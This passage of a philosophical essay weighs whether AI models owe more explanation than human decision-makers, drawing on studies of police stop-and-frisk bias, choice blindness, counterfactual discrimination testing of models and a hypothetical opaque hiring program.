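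If a network's features were impossible to describe, its owner could still meet the demand for a design-level explanation by listing them, but the list would help nobody. A better conclusion might be that people shouldn't use such a network for important decisions.

### Familiar mistakes and strange ones

Hill grants that models may be as transparent as people but argues that this is not good enough. Human decisions come from processes that evolved slowly, are much the same in everyone and are fairly safe, so we can tolerate not seeing them. Models change fast, and developers build them from different data for different purposes.

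Machines may fail in ways that people would not. Hill's extreme example, taken from writers who see AI as a threat to human survival, is a system that follows its instructions by turning the universe into paper clips. No judge would do that, however opaque her reasoning. The everyday example is prejudice, because people will go on being racist in predictable ways, but a model may be racist in new ways that are harder to detect.

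Several faults in image classifiers fit this description. A person wouldn't recognise a horse by a copyright tag or see a baseball in random noise. Models trained on the same photographs can also differ from one another, like the two networks that picked up different marks of one bird. But some faults are common to many models. The reasons produced by the models that judged hair colour never included gender. These few results can't show how varied models are in general, and Hill offers no measurements.

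Human bias is less familiar than this argument assumes. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) examines 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers could frisk anyone they stopped and believed had a weapon. They frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people.

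Researchers usually look for bias by comparing people about whom officers recorded the same facts. By that method, the gap between white people and the other two groups was 3 to 4 percentage points. Jung and colleagues instead used the recorded facts to estimate each person's chance of carrying a weapon. Among people with the same estimated chance, the gap was about 15 points.

The results differ because of factors like "furtive movements", which officers could record as a reason for a stop. These were correlated with race but poorly predicted who had a weapon. The usual method treats them as a legitimate difference between people, so most of the gap disappears.

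The 15-point gap is somewhat uncertain, since nobody knows which of the people who weren't frisked had weapons. But Jung and colleagues found that it would still be large if their risk estimates were wrong by half the rate at which frisks turned up a weapon, which was 1.7%.

A respectable reason hid the bias in these stops, as Hill fears could happen with models. A federal court had already ruled that the police made the stops with racial animus, but the size of the bias was much harder to see.

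Individual people aren't very consistent. Kim and Eisler (2026) point out in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* that a hiring manager may judge two identical résumés differently depending on her mood, the time of day and the order in which she reads them. A model applies the same criteria each time.

The stronger part of Hill's argument is that models can fail in ways nobody has thought to look for. This is a good reason to search a whole model for strange failures, but a weaker reason to explain every label. The argument also loses force as a model becomes familiar. Hill accepts that if only one kind of opaque AI existed, and it changed slowly and people had long observed it, it might not differ from human decision-makers in important ways. So a classifier that has worked unchanged for ten years might need less explanation than one updated last week.

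### Living up to a reason

In 2023 the philosopher Uwe Peters defended the reasons people give for their decisions, with an argument that holds even if those reasons are often false at first. A recruiter who says she rejected someone for lack of experience is committing herself to weighing experience in future. If she hires somebody with no experience the next day, people will call her inconsistent. This gives her a motive to make experience count, so her reason may become true of her later decisions.

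Methods like LIME have no such effect on the models they explain. Suppose one of them shows that a model predicts reoffending from a prisoner's age, when the model really uses ethnicity. The explanation will stay wrong until a programmer notices.

Peters relies partly on follow-ups to the experiment with swapped photographs. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) repeated it with 40 people, who later in the same session chose again between the same faces, this time with no photographs swapped.

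After an ordinary choice, participants picked the same face again 93.3% of the time. That fell to 56.6% after a swap, and to 43.8% when they hadn't noticed the swap. After more than half of the unnoticed swaps, they chose a face they had originally rejected.

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tried something similar with political opinions. They had 140 people mark on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 statements on topics such as schools and the environment. The tablet then secretly moved two of each person's answers to the opposite side of the scale. When the experimenter went over the answers with them, people corrected about half of the altered ones and accepted the rest as their own. Half of the participants only had to say what each answer was, and the others also had to give reasons for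 it.

Everyone then answered the same questions again on paper, once a few minutes later and once about a week later. The table gives the share of these answers that were on the opposite side from the person's original opinion.

| What happened to the first answer | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Tablet altered it, person accepted it | 73% | 41% |
| Tablet altered it, person corrected it | 10% | 10% |
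| Tablet left it alone | 11% | 12% |

Giving reasons made the change larger. When measured a few minutes later on a 100-point scale, accepted answers had moved about 17 points further than corrected ones among people who had only stated their answers, and about 26 points further among people who had given reasons. A second experiment with 232 people had similar results.

This is good evidence that giving a reason can change what a person does later. But the effect fades, and Strandberg and colleagues mention an earlier study of faces in which it was gone after a week. The experiments measured whether people kept to a position, not whether they kept to the reason they gave for it. Neither tested what Peters's argument requires, which is that someone who says he chose a face for its earrings will give more weight to earrings when he looks at new faces.

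Peters also argues that the rarity of accusations of inconsistency shows that people mostly live up to the reasons they give. But noticing an inconsistency requires comparing several decisions, and a rejected applicant usually sees only one. Peters expects this tendency to be strongest where colleagues check each other's work, as in medicine and the courts. He claims only that people are sometimes more transparent than models.

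An expert's hunches may have started out as reasons. A doctor can learn a rule, apply it for years and eventually forget why she trusts her judgement. Her judgement is then opaque even to her, but it still has a rational basis. Peters admits that prejudices can become habits in the same way.

Even when a commitment works, it comes too late to help the first applicant. If the recruiter rejected her because of her surname but told her she lacked experience, that explanation remains false even if the recruiter treats the next applicant better.

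Plunkett and colleagues trained models to report their preferences more accurately, which makes the reports fit the decisions. Developers might also be able to train a model to make decisions that fit its stated reasons, as Peters's commitments do for people.

Suppose a model's explanations cite the ears as the reason for labeling an animal a wolf, but the labels actually depend on snow in the background. Its developers could edit copies of each photograph, changing only the ears in some and only the background in others, and train the model to change its label when the ears change but not when the background does. If this worked on new photographs, the explanations would have become true.

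Peters thinks such training would defeat the purpose of using a complex model, which can pick up patterns too complicated for a simple explanation. That may be true of a model that diagnoses cancer from thousands of faint signs, but a model that stopped relying on snow would lose nothing useful. I worry more about other effects of the training.

If the stated reason is bad, the training will entrench it, just as giving reasons strengthened opinions that people had never held. The model might also learn to give vaguer reasons, which its decisions could match more easily. Developers could test for both problems with more edited photographs, so it would be easier to check whether a model had acted on its stated reasons than whether a recruiter had.

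### Running the same application twice

A simpler argument for asking more of models is that they are easier to test than people. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms as discrimination detectors*, argue that discrimination can be very hard to detect when people make the decisions. Algorithms have to be specified in far more detail, which gives investigators more ways to probe a decision.

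Suppose that a lender approves 50% of applicants with one kind of surname and 47% of otherwise similar applicants with another. If a loan officer makes the decisions, investigators have to compare two groups of real applicants. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% level of significance, they need about this many people in each group:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.47 × 0.53) / 0.03² ≈ 4,350

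At 400 applications a year, the officer would take more than 20 years to get through both groups. Even then, the investigators wouldn't know which applicants her bias had harmed.

If a model makes the decisions, investigators can take 4,000 applications with the favoured surname, change only the surname and run them again. If the bias always works in the same direction, about 120 approvals will turn into refusals, and they can see which ones.

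Kim and Eisler describe how this difference affects discrimination claims in the US. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*, the Supreme Court held that 1.5 million claims could not go ahead together, because leaving decisions to thousands of individual managers was not a specific enough practice. In 2025, by contrast, a federal court called the software company Workday's AI system for screening job applicants a "unified policy" and gave preliminary approval for a nationwide group claim. Language models can give different answers to the same question, but Kim and Eisler cite a study of about 361,000 résumés in which the racial and gender disparities were consistent across repeated runs.

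The main obstacle is that applicants can't rerun a model they don't have access to. Kim and Eisler think claimants need better access to data more than new laws against discrimination. Another difficulty is that many models never receive a person's race or name, so changing either has no effect, although a postcode may affect the result in much the same way. Investigators can instead use a test of results like the one for police stops, which works for both people and models.

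When a model is easy to test, difficulty is no excuse for not testing it, but a duty to test has to come from something else, such as the harm that discrimination does. That duty would fall mainly on the model's owner, who could test the model thoroughly without explaining anything to individual applicants.

### Control and privacy

People who work with a model may need explanations to stay in control of it. Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, gives the example of a doctor whose software reports skin cancer without an explanation. If she doesn't know when to rely on the software, she can't make an informed choice about whether to accept or overrule its result, but she is still responsible to her patient. Cheon thinks the people affected also need explanations, so they can tell whether their trust in the model is warranted.

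Cheon thinks stronger reasons can override this duty. For example, an emergency may leave no time for explanations, or an opaque model may be so much more accurate that patients are better off with it.

The doctor has a similar problem when a radiologist sends her a report. She can phone the radiologist and ask for reasons, but the reasons given may not be the real ones. To decide when to overrule the radiologist or the software, she mainly needs to know which kinds of cases each gets wrong. She might learn more from a thorough record of past errors than from an explanation of this diagnosis.

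Another argument, which Günther and Kasirzadeh mention in a footnote but don't develop, is that people have a right to privacy that machines lack. Many people would object to forcing a judge into a brain scanner even if it could reveal why she really chose a sentence, but inspecting a classifier's weights doesn't wrong the classifier.

Respect for privacy could justify asking less of people even if the reasons they give are poor. We may accept a judge's stated reasons out of respect for her rather than because we think they are complete. Still, privacy limits how we may investigate her decision more than what we may ask about it. She can keep most of her thoughts to herself, but other people are entitled to know her grounds for an official decision.

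A company can't claim this kind of privacy for its model. Its trade secrets are a commercial interest, which the CJEU allowed courts to weigh against a customer's interest in an explanation. But the people whose records are in the data do have a right to privacy. An insurer that explains Sarah's price by describing a real customer's accident may reveal something that customer wanted to keep private.

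### Applying for a government job

Vaassen argues that opacity can wrong people no matter who makes the decision. In the main example, every application for a government job goes through a program called GOV-1. It is fair, and it chooses better candidates than any committee or other program could. Rejected applicants can ask for a different system to reconsider them. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers on its questionnaire.

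A student who wants to work for the government therefore can't tell whether she should aim for high grades, study abroad or keep her role in the student union. She also can't judge how much of her time the ambition is worth, compared with friends, a family or learning the sitar. Despite GOV-1's excellent record, she lacks the information she needs to shape her own life, and this is what Vaassen means by a threat to autonomy.

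It makes no difference to the student whether GOV-1 is a program or a committee whose preferences nobody knows. The argument therefore supports asking for more explanation from both, under the same standard.

It also helps decide what to explain. Vaassen wants people to know about patterns that hold across many cases. An applicant has little use for knowing that a certain kind of Twitter name raises a few people's chances by 0.02%, but she needs to know if she has almost no chance without a degree. She should also hear about several ways to improve her chances, because an evening course may be easy for one person and impossible for another. The explanation has to be faithful, since a plausible but false one could lead her to spend years on the wrong preparation.

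Openness also has drawbacks. If GOV-1 favours graduates of expensive private universities, publishing this may mostly help people who can afford to attend one. If it favours members of debating clubs, students may join just to improve their applications, making membership a less reliable sign of skill. Vaassen also warns that experts who must give reasons everyone can follow may stop relying on reasons that only other experts understand.

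The argument is strongest for information that people get before they apply, about things they can change. Someone rejected for her age learns only that she should stop trying, though she may also want to know the reason so that she can contest the decision. The argument doesn't support explaining the grey animal's label, because people don't plan their lives around how a classifier labels an animal.

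Members of a committee may give an honest account of their reasons and still not tell applicants everything that counts, because they may be biased against foreign names without knowing it. To find out, they could study their past decisions or have someone slip in invented applications that differ only in the name. Few committees do this, and it would take them far longer than it takes a company to run the same test on a model.
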